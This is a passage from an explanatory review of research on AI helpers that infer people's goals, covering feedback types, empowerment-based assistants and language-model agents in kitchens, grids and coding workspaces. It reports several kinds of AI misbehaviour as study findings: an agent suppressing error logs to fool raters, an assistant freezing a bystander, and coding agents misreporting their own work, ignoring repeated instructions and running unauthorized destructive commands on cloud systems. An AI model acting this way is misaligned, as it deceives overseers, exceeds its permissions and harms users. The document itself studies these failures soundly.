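The intact vase also fits this scheme, with the states in which Alice could have left the room as the options.

Some kinds of feedback carry more information than others. Suppose a robot doesn't know whether the woman wants the soup on the table or the counter, or whether she minds if it crosses the rug. It starts with a probability of 25% for each of the four combinations. A trajectory scores 1 for getting the soup to the right place. It loses 1 for crossing the rug if she minds, or for a needless detour if she doesn't. With β = 2 and these invented scores, three kinds of feedback have the following effects:

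| What she wants | She prefers the detour when shown two routes to the table | She carries soup to the table by the detour | She switches the robot off as it is about to cross the rug to the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup on the table, nobody on the rug | 44% | 78% | 25% |
| Soup on the counter, nobody on the rug | 44% | 10% | 44% |
| Soup on the table, rug doesn't matter | 6% | 10% | 6% |
| Soup on the counter, rug doesn't matter | 6% | 1% | 25% |

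The robot learns nothing from the comparison about where she wants the soup, because both routes end at the table. The demonstration is evidence about both the destination and the rug, since she could have gone to the counter. Jeon and colleagues illustrate the same difference in a grid with a rug, where fewer reward functions are consistent with a demonstration than with a comparison. Switching the robot off mainly shows that its plan was wrong. The plan would have been ideal only if she wanted the soup on the table and didn't care about the rug, and the probability of that falls from 25% to 6%. But the robot can't tell whether the destination, the route or both were wrong.

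The demonstration's advantage depends on the robot being right about her options. If the counter was covered in dirty pans, she couldn't have put the soup there, so her choice of the table is weak evidence of what she prefers. Jeon and colleagues warn of this risk. A comparison specifies the two routes she saw, but with a demonstration, the robot has to assume what else she could have done.

### A push on the arm

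People who share a workspace with a robot will eventually push it. Robots have usually treated a push as a disturbance, at best giving way safely and then resuming what they were doing. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) argues that people often push on purpose because the robot is doing the task wrong, so the robot should learn from the push.

A push moves the arm at only one moment, so the robot has to work out what it implies for the rest of the movement. In the approach Jeon and colleagues describe, the robot smoothly bends its planned path to pass through the point the person pushed the arm to, while keeping the same start and end. It then looks for a reward function under which this new path is better than the paths other pushes would have produced. If the person pushes the arm down while it carries a full glass, the robot can keep the glass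 low for the rest of the trip and on later trips.

But people don't push precisely. When she moves the arm away from the china, she may accidentally lower it too, and the robot should not conclude that she cares about its height. Losey and colleagues therefore try to reduce such unintended learning. They report that learning from pushes improved the robot's performance and people's satisfaction with it. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) goes further by interpreting several pushes together, which makes sense if, for instance, her second push undoes a side effect of her first.

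When a person pushes a robot, she is often correcting how it reaches a goal it already knows. These corrections can teach the robot some of the limits within her wider purpose, such as keeping clear of the china, even if she never states them.

### Approval for what people can see

Raters can judge only what they believe happened. In an example from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), an agent installs a driver and other software, and a rater judges its work from a log. The agent can add a short command that discards error messages. If it does, and a step fails after the driver has installed successfully, the rater sees no further messages and has to guess whether the agent has hidden an error.

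Suppose, for illustration, that the rater gives −5 for a failure and 0 if nothing went wrong. An agent that fails and leaves the error in the log gets −5. If it hides the error, and the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log conceals a failure, it gets 0.2 × −5 + 0.8 × 0 = −1. The software is equally broken in both cases, but the agent gains 4 points by hiding the error, and reinforcement learning will make it more likely to do so again.

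A suspicious rater reduces this incentive, but removes it only by treating every empty log as a certain failure. If the rater thinks there is an 80% chance of a hidden error, the agent gets −4, which is still better than −5.

The raters in DeepMind's simulated house watched each episode from the solver's point of view, so they could see whatever the agent could see. This makes it harder for an agent to exploit a difference between its view and theirs, though they would still miss a vase that fell over behind it. The woman in the kitchen has no such recording. If the robot chips a plate while she is in the dining room and puts the plate at the bottom of the stack, she may praise the robot for tidying up.

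Sharing an environment doesn't mean seeing the same parts of it. The assistance games described earlier assume that both players see the complete state and each other's actions. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies games in which the person and the helper each receive their own observations, with probabilities

O(o_H, o_A | s′, a_H, a_A)

where o_H is what the person observes, o_A is what the helper observes, s′ is the new state, and a_H and a_A are their actions. What the person sees can therefore depend on what the helper does, such as which way round it puts a cracked plate.

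In an assistance game, unlike in RLHF, hiding the crack does not in itself benefit the robot, because the shared reward depends on the state of the plate rather than her opinion of it. But the robot can still misread her. If she leaves the cracked plate on the table, it may infer that she doesn't mind cracks when she hasn't noticed this one. To interpret her behaviour correctly, it has to keep track of what she has seen as well as what she wants.

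This also makes the game harder to solve, because the shortcut of planning for an imaginary coordinator requires both players to see the complete state. With separate observations, the problem is as hard in general as planning for any two cooperating agents who each know things the other doesn't.

### Rewarding a guess over a question

RLHF can also discourage a helper from staying uncertain about what someone wants. Suppose a robot is asked to lay the table, and raters compare two first responses. In one, the robot immediately lays two places, and in the other, it asks how many people are coming. If 60% of raters have a dinner for two in mind, they may prefer the response that gets the job done, while the other 40% prefer the question. A reward model that fits these choices will score the guess higher than the question by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. An agent trained to maximize this score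 will then lay two places every time.

But asking can be the better choice, as it was at the same 60% odds in the earlier example. The raters compared only the first move, so their choices didn't reflect how the answer would help with later ones. Counting preferences also ignores how strongly people hold them. The raters who wanted two places lose a few seconds to a question, while the others lose much more to a wrong guess.

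This problem comes from what people judge, and it can be avoided. DeepMind's instructions told raters to give a positive mark if the agent responded to "Put the ball in the box" by asking whether the setter meant the white ball or the red one. During practice, however, the setter was a recording that couldn't answer new questions, so an agent could earn a reward for asking without learning to use the reply.

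Another remedy is to score whole conversations, so that a useful question gets credit for the help that follows. *UserRL* (2025) trains agents in eight environments with simulated users. Scoring the whole conversation worked better than giving individual turns finely graded rewards. Like the agents in the simulated house, these agents had to learn from examples before reinforcement learning could help them much. Their skills transferred to other simulated users and, in some tests, to real people.

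*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) presents a method that learns from real users' conversations with a language model, using both the feedback they give naturally as they talk and their longer history. If the woman says "No, there are three of us", she tells the helper that its last action was wrong and also what to do instead, which a low rating wouldn't tell it. She is also the person it is trying to help, unlike a rater watching a recording of her kitchen.

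The method clearly outperformed strong alternatives when the researchers measured results for individual users. This is good evidence against the claim that learning from human feedback must ignore who the user is and what they said earlier. It does less to address the worry about uncertainty, because a model can serve a user better by remembering her habits without getting any better at noticing when she wants something different. The training data was a fixed set of past conversations. The researchers expect larger gains from a model that keeps learning while people use it, since people would then be reacting to its latest behaviour.

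## Helping without inferring the goal

A robot may not know whether the woman in the kitchen is laying the table or packing to move house, but in either case she would be glad if it moved the heavy box blocking the dining-room door. Some researchers build helpers that increase what a person is able to do, without inferring what she wants, and leave the choice to her. These helpers don't need a list of possible goals, so they avoid the mistakes a robot can make when the person's actual goal isn't on its list.

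### Counting what a person can bring about

*Empowerment* is the influence that a person's actions have over future states. For a person in state s, it is:

E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s), where I(A; S_T | s) = H(S_T | s) − H(S_T | A, s)

Here A is a sequence of T actions and S_T is the state that follows them. H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, and four have 2 bits. The first H is the uncertainty about the final state for someone who doesn't know her actions, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once they know them. The difference, called *mutual information*, measures how much her actions determine the final state. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. If nothing happens by chance, the second H is zero and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states she can reach in T steps.

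Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"), illustrate this with a robot that controls four doors. Door A is too narrow for the person, B and C lead to different rooms, and D leads to the same room as C. Suppose she is in the hall and has time to go through one door:

| Open doors | Where she can end up | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hall | 0 bits |
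| A | Hall | 0 bits |
| B | Hall, room B | 1 bit |
| B and C | Hall, room B, room C | 1.58 bits |
| All four | Hall, room B, room C | 1.58 bits |

Opening B and C gives her every option the doors allow. A robot that tried to infer her goal might open only B when she wanted to go to C.

The second H matters if the robot picks her up and carries her to a room at random. She could end up in any of the rooms, but her actions would not affect which one, so her empowerment would be zero. Clearing someone's path therefore scores higher than carrying her along it, though a person with a broken ankle might prefer to be carried.

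### A person walled in by blocks

Du and colleagues compared this approach with goal inference in a small grid. A simulated person heads straight for a goal, but heavy blocks surround her on all four sides and only the helper can move them. The table covers 100 trials with different goals.

| Helper | Person reached the goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.9 |
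| Infers it from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers it from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximizes her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The failures in goal inference happened because the helper had moved a block onto the true goal. The simulated person then waited next to the block, which gave the helper no new evidence, so neither moved until the trial ended at 1,000 steps. A real person would probably point or complain much sooner, so the test makes goal inference look more fragile than it would be in a kitchen. The gap was also much smaller when the blocks trapped the person in a corner. There, helpers with a wrong or very long list of possible goals still succeeded in at least 90% of trials.

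### Twenty people land a spacecraft

Calculating empowerment exactly takes too long for a helper that has to react in real time. Du and colleagues therefore used a rough substitute that simulates ten random action sequences from the current position and measures how widely their end points vary. They tested it in Lunar Lander, the game in which Reddy and colleagues had inferred players' false beliefs about gravity.

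Twenty people shared control of the craft with two versions of an AI copilot that couldn't see the landing site. Both versions learned from a reward for landing at the site, and the second also received a small bonus for empowerment. Du and colleagues report that people landed successfully 17% of the time with the first and 33% with the second, a highly significant difference. People also agreed more strongly that the second copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They felt somewhat more in control with it too, but that difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions.

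The bonus led the copilot to slow and steady the craft, which left the human pilot free to steer. When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, presumably because a craft in the air has more places to go than one on the ground. Achieving a goal often uses up options, so a helper that values only options may get in the way.

This study tested the copilots with real people, whose goal was to land at a particular site. But it did not test help that ignores goals altogether, because both copilots learned from a reward for reaching the right site.

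### Learning how much a person's actions matter

Random simulations work less well as the environment becomes more complicated. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues measure *effective empowerment*, which is the influence of the actions a person actually takes rather than the most influence she could have. For her action a in state s, it is the average of

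log [P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s)]

where s⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later time. If soup follows 80% of the time when she adds an onion but only 40% of the time on average, the soup contributes log₂(0.8/0.4), or 1 bit.

The helper learns to estimate this ratio from experience. It trains one network to predict the future from the situation and both players' actions, and another to predict it from the situation and the helper's action alone. Each network learns by picking the state that actually followed out of a set that also includes states that followed other situations. The helper's reward is the difference between the two predictions, so it is higher when the person's action has more effect on the future.

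Myers and colleagues also prove a link between empowerment and what people want. For a Boltzmann-rational person with rationality parameter β,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × (average reward)

where e is about 2.72. Raising her empowerment therefore raises a floor under her average reward. The proof assumes that the helper looks far enough ahead, that she can reach every state eventually, and that her possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. The last assumption is a poor description of people, who are far more likely to want forks on the table than forks in the bath.

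With two blocks in the grid, the new method did as well as AvE but learned more slowly. With more blocks it did much better, while AvE did worse than a helper that moved at random. Myers and colleagues then ran tests in Overcooked, where the partner was a program that imitates human players. The table shows average rewards.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random actions |
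|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Ring-shaped | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the helper learned to wait until its partner put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full. This looks like following the partner's lead. The helper's advantage over reward inference is less impressive, because the reward-inference helper did no better than random in the ring-shaped kitchen and much worse than random in the cramped one. A stronger method of inferring goals might have outperformed the helper. The experiments also didn't include real people.

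### A coding assistant that stops early

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code. These assistants often propose a long block of code, and the programmer who accepts it then has to find and fix the one wrong assumption in it. The paper's method trains the assistant to write what is obvious and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

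To create a training example, a language model reads part of a program and estimates the probability of each *token* (a short piece of text) that comes next. The assistant then learns to write the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.6. Multiplying these one at a time gives combined probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.55, so the example ends after the third token.

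The justification is that the mutual information between an action and the future can't exceed the entropy of the action. If what she will type is easy to predict, typing it gives her little influence, and the assistant may as well do it. But an unpredictable action can also have little influence. For example, the name she gives a variable is hard to predict but barely affects the program.

A language model played the programmer in tests on 554 problems. The table shows the percentage solved with the trained assistant and, after the slash, with the best alternative. The alternatives included untrained models and models trained to write suggestions of a fixed or random length.

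| Assistant | Gemma-3-27B as programmer | Llama-3.3-70B as programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 / 7.0 | 28.2 / 17.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8 / 10.1 | 21.8 / 19.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0 / 10.1 | 24.9 / 17.4 |

The improvement is clear in every case except Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.3-70B, where it is about the size of the standard error. These results compare assistants with one another, not with a programmer working alone.

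Eighteen people then spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants on a problem they had already tried unaided. Fourteen preferred the empowering assistant to an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit. Participants accepted 8.1% of the empowering assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. But it made about 208 suggestions per person, while the other made 333, so by these averages people accepted fewer of its suggestions in total (about 17, compared with 21). Its suggestions were also about half as long. People may have preferred it just because it interrupted them less, which would still be a good reason to build such an assistant.

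This assistant still makes some inferences, since its instructions are to try to infer what code the programmer wants next. It predicts her next action without guessing the goal of her task.

### When it pays to know the goal

The household tests of NOPA seem to contradict these results. Puig and colleagues included an empowerment-based helper that sampled 20 goals at random at every step, regardless of what its partner had done. It predicted how someone would pursue each goal and worked on the subgoal that appeared most often in those predictions. This gave only a small speedup, and Puig and colleagues concluded that a helper must infer the goal during the task to be effective.

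That conclusion is broader than the test supports. The helper never calculated anyone's influence over future states, and it worked only with a simulated partner. The way it sampled goals may also have hurt its performance. Of the 661 possible goals, 630 involve filling the dishwasher or the fridge. If the helper sampled all goals with equal probability, about 95% of its samples involved those two chores, even when the partner was laying a table.

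Still, a helper that used the exact formula would probably have struggled as well. The partner can already put any fork on any table if she has time, because nothing in the apartment blocks her. Fetching forks brings some arrangements closer, but fetching the salmon does the same for others, so a helper guided by empowerment has no reason to prefer the forks. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) derives a formal limit of this kind, which applies when a person can control more features of the environment than she has possible goals. This is true of a kitchen at dinnertime, where she could move hundreds of things but has only a few likely reasons to move them.

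Both sets of results can therefore be right. In the grid, the person was walled in, so moving a block out of her way helped with almost any goal. In the apartment, each goal called for different objects, and the score depended on speed. Even in the grid, the helper with a short, correct list of goals took about half as many steps as the one that maximized empowerment. Empowerment is most useful when the list of goals may be wrong and many goals share an obstacle, while inference is better when goals are specific and time is short.

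A robot could use both goal inference and empowerment, as Du and colleagues suggest. It could move the box out of the doorway straight away and wait for the third plate before fetching forks. A helper stuck beside a blocked goal could also switch to empowerment, which would lead it to move the block.

Neither approach protects a wider purpose that involves having fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which limits where they can go on holiday. Similarly, if the woman locks the biscuits away so she won't eat them before dinner, a robot that maximizes her empowerment has a reason to unlock the cupboard.

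### The other people in the house

Suppose the robot clears the dining-room door by stacking the boxes in front of her daughter's bedroom. The woman can now go where she likes, but her daughter can't leave the room. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using a five-by-five grid with a user, a bystander and an assistant that learned to help only the user. The user and the bystander were programs with their own goals. The table shows how often, in 100 layouts per row, the bystander had less effective empowerment with this assistant than with one that acted at random.

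| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Inferring the user's goal did not protect the bystander either, and it was much worse for the bystander when the assistant had more power. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The other assistant's calculation assumed that the bystander would move at random, so that assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander.

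These percentages count both harm and failure to help as disempowerment. In one layout, a box traps the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant doesn't move the box. This counts as disempowerment because an assistant acting at random would sometimes move it, though the bystander is no worse off than with no assistant. In another layout, the assistant pushes boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stays on the goal for the rest of the episode, which is plainly harmful.

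An assistant can instead maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user's reward fell significantly. The sum gave both people equal weight, but the mathematics doesn't determine whether a bystander should count as much as the user.

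*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes measuring each person's power by her ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals, then combining these measures across people with methods from the theory of collective choice. The helper doesn't have to know what anyone currently wants, but it needs a model of humans, and an error in that model could lead it to misjudge what people can do.

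## Language-model agents in shared digital workspaces

Suppose the woman really is moving house, and she books a removal truck on her laptop. An AI agent running on the same laptop can see each page she opens and each button she clicks, and it can also click and type. The screen is then a shared environment, as is a code repository or phone account that she and an agent can both change. These environments are convenient to study because the computer records every action exactly. But a lot still happens out of the agent's sight. If her brother rings to say he is bringing a sofa, the agent will see her switch to a bigger truck without knowing why.

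Most of these agents are language models that can use *tools*, which are programs for tasks such as searching a website, editing a file or looking up a customer. Large models gave uneven help in the MindZero experiments, but screens and code should suit them better because both are mostly text.

### From clicks to a goal

Many researchers train agents to turn an instruction, such as "book a restaurant", into the right clicks. In *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*, Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2024) instead gave a model the clicks and screenshots and had it write the instruction. They could reuse existing recordings of people carrying out tasks on websites and Android phones, because each recording comes with a description of the original task.

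Two descriptions *match* if every reasonable way of carrying out either one would also carry out the other. Buying the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh always means buying a train ticket to Edinburgh, but a train ticket to Edinburgh isn't always the earliest, so those two descriptions match only partially. When human judges checked 100 answers from each set of recordings, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the original task in 58% of the web sessions and 57% of the phone sessions, and GPT-4 matched it in 44% and 59%.

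Both were large models running in data centres, so the woman would have to send them pictures of everything she did, perhaps including her bank balance. A model small enough to run on her own device would be more private, but small models struggle to follow a whole session at once. Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models, Big Results*, a study from Google, therefore split the job into two stages:

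1. For each action, a small model looks at the screenshot and the action, along with the steps just before and after. It writes down the relevant details on the screen and what the user did. If it also speculates about what the user wants, it puts this in a separate field, which the system deletes.
2. A second small model reads all these summaries in order and writes a short description of the user's goal.

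The deleted field gives models a place to put the guesses they tend to add to summaries anyway, since an early wrong guess can mislead the second stage. Cohen and colleagues had a related problem when they trained the second model. The training answers sometimes included details that the summaries had missed, so the model learned to invent details. They fixed this by removing those details from the training answers.

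To score an answer, the researchers split it and the original task into separate facts. *Precision* is the share of facts in the answer that also appear in the original task, and *recall* is the share of facts in the original task that the answer includes. Suppose the woman's task was to book a truck, in Leeds, for Friday. If the model writes that she wants to book the cheapest truck in Leeds, with insurance, two of the answer's four facts are correct (the truck and Leeds), so precision is 0.5. The answer includes two of the task's three facts, so recall is 0.67. The *F1 score* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.57.

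These are the average F1 scores:

| Method | Websites | Android apps |
|---|---|---|
| Small model (Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B), whole session | 0.659 | 0.594 |
| The same, with extra training on whole sessions | 0.653 | 0.611 |
| The same, in two stages | 0.752 | 0.630 |
| Large model (Gemini 1.5 Pro), whole session | 0.730 | 0.634 |

The scoring uses a language model and varies by about 0.016 between runs, so the small model in two stages performs about as well as the large one. All these models are now old, but the benefit of summarizing each step first is likely to outlast the scores. A small model from another developer also benefited, though less on websites.

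The Android scores are low partly because some of the original tasks left no evidence. If someone sets out to delete all emails from a particular sender and there aren't any, the recording shows only a search. When experts wrote new descriptions of 100 Android sessions based on the recordings, the two-stage score on those sessions rose from 0.596 to 0.701.

### The cheapest truck or the one with the right wheels

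Even a perfect reader of screens would get some goals wrong. Berkovitch and colleagues asked two people who work on language technology to write down the goals behind 50 web sessions and 50 phone sessions. A judge then checked how often the descriptions matched:

| | Websites | Android phones |
|---|---|---|
| A person's guess matches the original task | 80% | 76% |
| The two people's guesses match each other | 81% | 94% |

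In Berkovitch and colleagues' results, people identified the original task 80% and 76% of the time. Cohen and colleagues instead cite these figures as the rates at which people agreed with each other, and suggest treating human agreement as a practical upper limit for this task. But on phones, the two people agreed with each other much more often than they were right, so agreement between observers is a poor substitute for a record of what the user wanted.

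The observers' mistakes on phones often came from tasks that were already complete. For example, someone whose task was to turn on the Wi-Fi opened the settings and found it already on. Both observers saw a person looking at the Wi-Fi settings and reasonably inferred that looking at them was the goal.

On websites, the observers usually lacked evidence of why the user had chosen something. In one session, the task was to book a truck with 12-inch wheels, and the user picked the only listed truck that had them, which was also the cheapest. Both observers wrote that the user wanted the cheapest truck.

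Someone who wants the lowest price and someone who wants those wheels would both choose this truck, so the choice is as uninformative as the woman's second plate. The observers fall back on what people usually want and guess price, which is sensible but wrong here. A single earlier click, such as sorting the list by price or ticking a box for wheel size, could have shown which the user wanted.

The mistake does no harm while the agent only describes what happened, but if the woman asks for "the same again" next month and a different truck is now the cheapest, the agent will book the wrong one. An agent that shares the screen with her could avoid this by pointing out a cheaper truck with different wheels and seeing whether she switches, or just by asking her. The 80% is therefore a limit on what two people could infer by watching, and interaction might raise it.

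This limit was also measured under simplified conditions, with users who knew what they wanted, pursued one task at a time and, on the web, stayed on a single site. Berkovitch and colleagues expect real users to jump between tasks and change their minds, which would make their goals harder to infer. Both studies tested inference of the task goal, including conditions such as the size of a truck's wheels, but not of the user's reason for needing the truck.

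### When the user has half the controls

In those two studies, the models only watched. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) puts an agent to work in a simulated phone company, where a customer with a faulty phone asks for help. The agent has 13 tools for reading and changing the customer's account, and the customer has 30 for checking and changing the phone. If the phone is in airplane mode, the agent has to get the customer to check the setting and turn it off, because it can't do either itself.

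A language model, GPT-4.1, plays the customer. The benchmark has 114 of these tasks, and a program decides whether each one succeeded by checking the final state, for example whether the phone has a connection. Barres and colleagues compared three conditions:

- **Shared control.** The agent and the customer each use their own tools and talk to each other.
- **No user.** The agent gets a written summary of the problem and of what would count as solving it, and operates both the account and the phone.
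- **Known plan.** The agent gets the full list of steps in advance, but still needs the customer to carry out some of them.

With shared control, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks and o4-mini solved 42%. Without a user, their success rates were 18 and 25 percentage points higher, respectively. Knowing the plan also helped, especially for o4-mini. So the agents failed partly because they couldn't work out the plan and partly because they couldn't get the user to carry it out.

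Barres and colleagues attribute the drop in performance when agents share control, compared with working alone, to the demands of communication and coordination. Those demands probably explain most of the drop, but some of it may come from having to find out what is wrong, because the agent working alone started with a clear summary of the problem and the other agent had to extract it from a conversation. Long tasks were difficult with or without shared control. With shared control, almost no task that needed more than seven actions succeeded, and the advantage of working alone was smaller on long tasks.

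Agents also tended to do better when the simulated customer was a 41-year-old office administrator who is used to her phone than when it was a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technical terms baffling. An agent helping the librarian has to work out what she understood by "restart the phone" as well as what is wrong with the phone. The benchmark measures this skill only roughly, because Barres and colleagues didn't explicitly model the gap in knowledge between an expert and a beginner.

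A simulated customer can also make mistakes in playing its role. Human reviewers found such mistakes in 16% of the phone-company conversations they checked, and in 6% the mistake made the task impossible. Mistakes were much more common in two older tests where the customer could talk but had no tools, appearing in 40% of conversations in the shop test and 47% in the airline test. Having a phone to operate apparently helps the simulated customer stay in its role, because it can read the signal strength instead of making it up.

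τ²-Bench tests coordination more than it tests whether an agent can infer intentions. The customer announces the task goal by saying, for instance, that mobile data isn't working. The agent has to infer the fault, and perhaps whether the customer has followed the last instruction correctly, but it doesn't have to guess what the customer wants.

The agents in these tests also used models from early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. But a more recent test suggests that working with a user is still difficult for much stronger models. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated developer gives a coding agent incomplete instructions and reveals further requirements gradually, like the travellers in UserBench. The developer also inspects the agent's work and asks for changes. The strongest models succeeded roughly half as often as when they got the complete task at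 the start, even though the finished code had to pass the same tests. They often recovered most of what the developer wanted, but missing one feature can be enough to fail the tests.

### What people think but don't type

Simulated users have goals that someone wrote for them. Real users' intentions are harder to find out because the users have to report them. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people online to chat with an AI model about tasks of their own choosing. As they chatted, the participants noted their reasons for sending each message and their reactions to each reply. They wrote 10,174 notes, which the AI could not see.

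In one conversation, a user asks how to prepare for a trip. The note beside the message shows that the user is anxious and has little experience of travelling abroad. The AI replies with a standard checklist, which the user finds generic and unhelpful about the conference they are travelling for. But in the next message, the user mentions none of this and only asks for a more structured breakdown.

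Jin and colleagues then asked three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6) to infer the notes from the conversations. A language model scored each guess from 1 to 5 for how closely it matched what the user had written, with 2 meaning minimal overlap and 3 meaning partial overlap. The average was 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions. The models did poorly on reactions even though they could use the user's next message, when there was one.

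Perhaps nobody could do much better, since, as Jin and colleagues note, different reasons can lead to the same message. The truck example had the same problem, but the question here is harder. Still, the notes contain information that the conversations lack. When the same three models had to predict what a user would say next, access to the notes raised their average score from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100. Even with notes on what the user was thinking, their predictions were usually far off.

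This is one of the few tests that examine inferences about a real person's wider purpose and check them against a record that doesn't depend on the helper. The record is flawed because people who have to write down a reason may think of a better one than they had, and they can report only the reasons they are aware of. The study also covered conversations rather than shared workspaces, where an assistant that had watched the user register for the conference might have guessed why the checklist didn't satisfy them.

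### What coding logs show about corrections

Programmers already share a workspace with AI agents every day. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to log their work with coding agents in public repositories. After checking language models' labels against human judgments, the researchers used the models to label most of what happened in the sessions.

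Baumann and colleagues measured interruptions and corrections in sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they let it finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something had failed. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

Users sometimes correct an agent because it did the job badly, so their corrections don't show that it misunderstands them half the time. If a developer asks for a login page and gets one that crashes, the agent understood the request but wrote faulty code. A correction also doesn't mean that a session is going badly. The researchers' model rated 87.5% of sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and corrects the details.

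Asking more questions might prevent some of these corrections, but agents can also ask too many. In *MM-tau-p²*, Purwar and Choudhary (2026) tested customer-service agents on tasks adapted from τ²-Bench and found that they asked nearly every necessary question, along with many unnecessary ones. This is weak evidence because the users were simulated and language models did the scoring, but it shows that not every agent asks too few questions.

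Better agents seem to need less correcting. *SWE-Together* (2026) turned real coding sessions into repeatable tests with a simulated user, and the agents that solved more of the tasks also received far fewer corrections. The simulated user can't interrupt an agent or edit files, as a real developer would. The simulated user also works best when the goal is clear from the start, so the tests contain few of the ambiguous requests where inferring intentions would help most.

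To find out how often a misread intention is the cause, someone has to look at what the corrections were about. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, did this for 20,574 sessions, 5,785 of which came from an earlier release of SWE-chat. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer's pushback showed that the agent had departed from what the developer had asked for or meant. Each episode could have more than one label, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

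| What the agent did | Share of 16,118 episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% |

That is about 4,300 misread intentions, or about one for every five sessions. In 44% of these cases, the developer had left an important gap in the request and the agent filled it with something plausible. For example, one developer who asked for pagination wanted pages to click through, but the agent built a list that keeps loading as the user scrolls. It makes sense for the agent to ask about such a gap, because it has two readings in mind or could easily think of a second.

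The labels are fairly reliable. Two experts judged 93% of a sample of episodes to be genuine, and GPT-5.4's labels for what went wrong agreed with the experts' 84% of the time. Its labels for causes, such as the gaps in the requests, are less certain and agreed with the experts' 72% of the time.

But an episode can appear in this table only if the developer complained. A developer who rewrites the agent's code without comment, or gives up and closes the window, leaves no complaint to count. Jin and colleagues found about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in the notes they collected, but only 450 in the users' messages from the same conversations. If developers are as reluctant to complain as those users, the true number of misread intentions could be twice as high, though people working on their own code may complain more readily than people chatting for a study.

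Successful inferences are even harder to count. When an agent correctly guesses something the developer never mentioned, the developer has no reason to comment, and the log looks the same as if no guess had been needed. The logs therefore can't show how often agents infer intentions correctly, because there is no count of the times they had to. Tang and colleagues also studied only what developers asked for and what they meant by it, leaving out preferences and values because a chat log doesn't contain enough evidence to judge them. Developers who publish their sessions may not be typical.

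### Knowing an intention and heeding it

In the most common failure in Tang and colleagues' table, the agent broke a constraint the developer had stated, which is not a failure of inference. One developer wanted a minimal change to let a single database column contain blanks, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. Others told agents to stop asking for confirmation, or to mark a task as done only after the developer had approved it, and the agents carried on as before despite repeated complaints. In the most serious cases, agents ran destructive commands that nobody had authorized, including changes to cloud systems that put users' data at risk.

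Tang and colleagues attribute 74% of the broken constraints to a failure to follow instructions. Better inverse planning would not prevent these failures, just as it would not help a robot that is told "leave those alone, they were my grandmother's" and moves the china anyway.

The two kinds of failure aren't always clearly distinct. An agent may lose track of an instruction from three hours earlier, or decide that it applied only to the previous task, and either is partly a failure to understand the instruction. The session log shows that the agent broke the rule, but not whether it was still keeping track of the rule. Still, a developer who has repeated a rule several times has made the intention about as easy to infer as possible.

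In an assistance game, the helper shares the person's reward, so once it learns what the person wants, it acts on that. A language model's behaviour comes from its training, which may have rewarded something other than what the current user wants. If so, learning more about the user improves the agent's predictions but does not necessarily change what it does.

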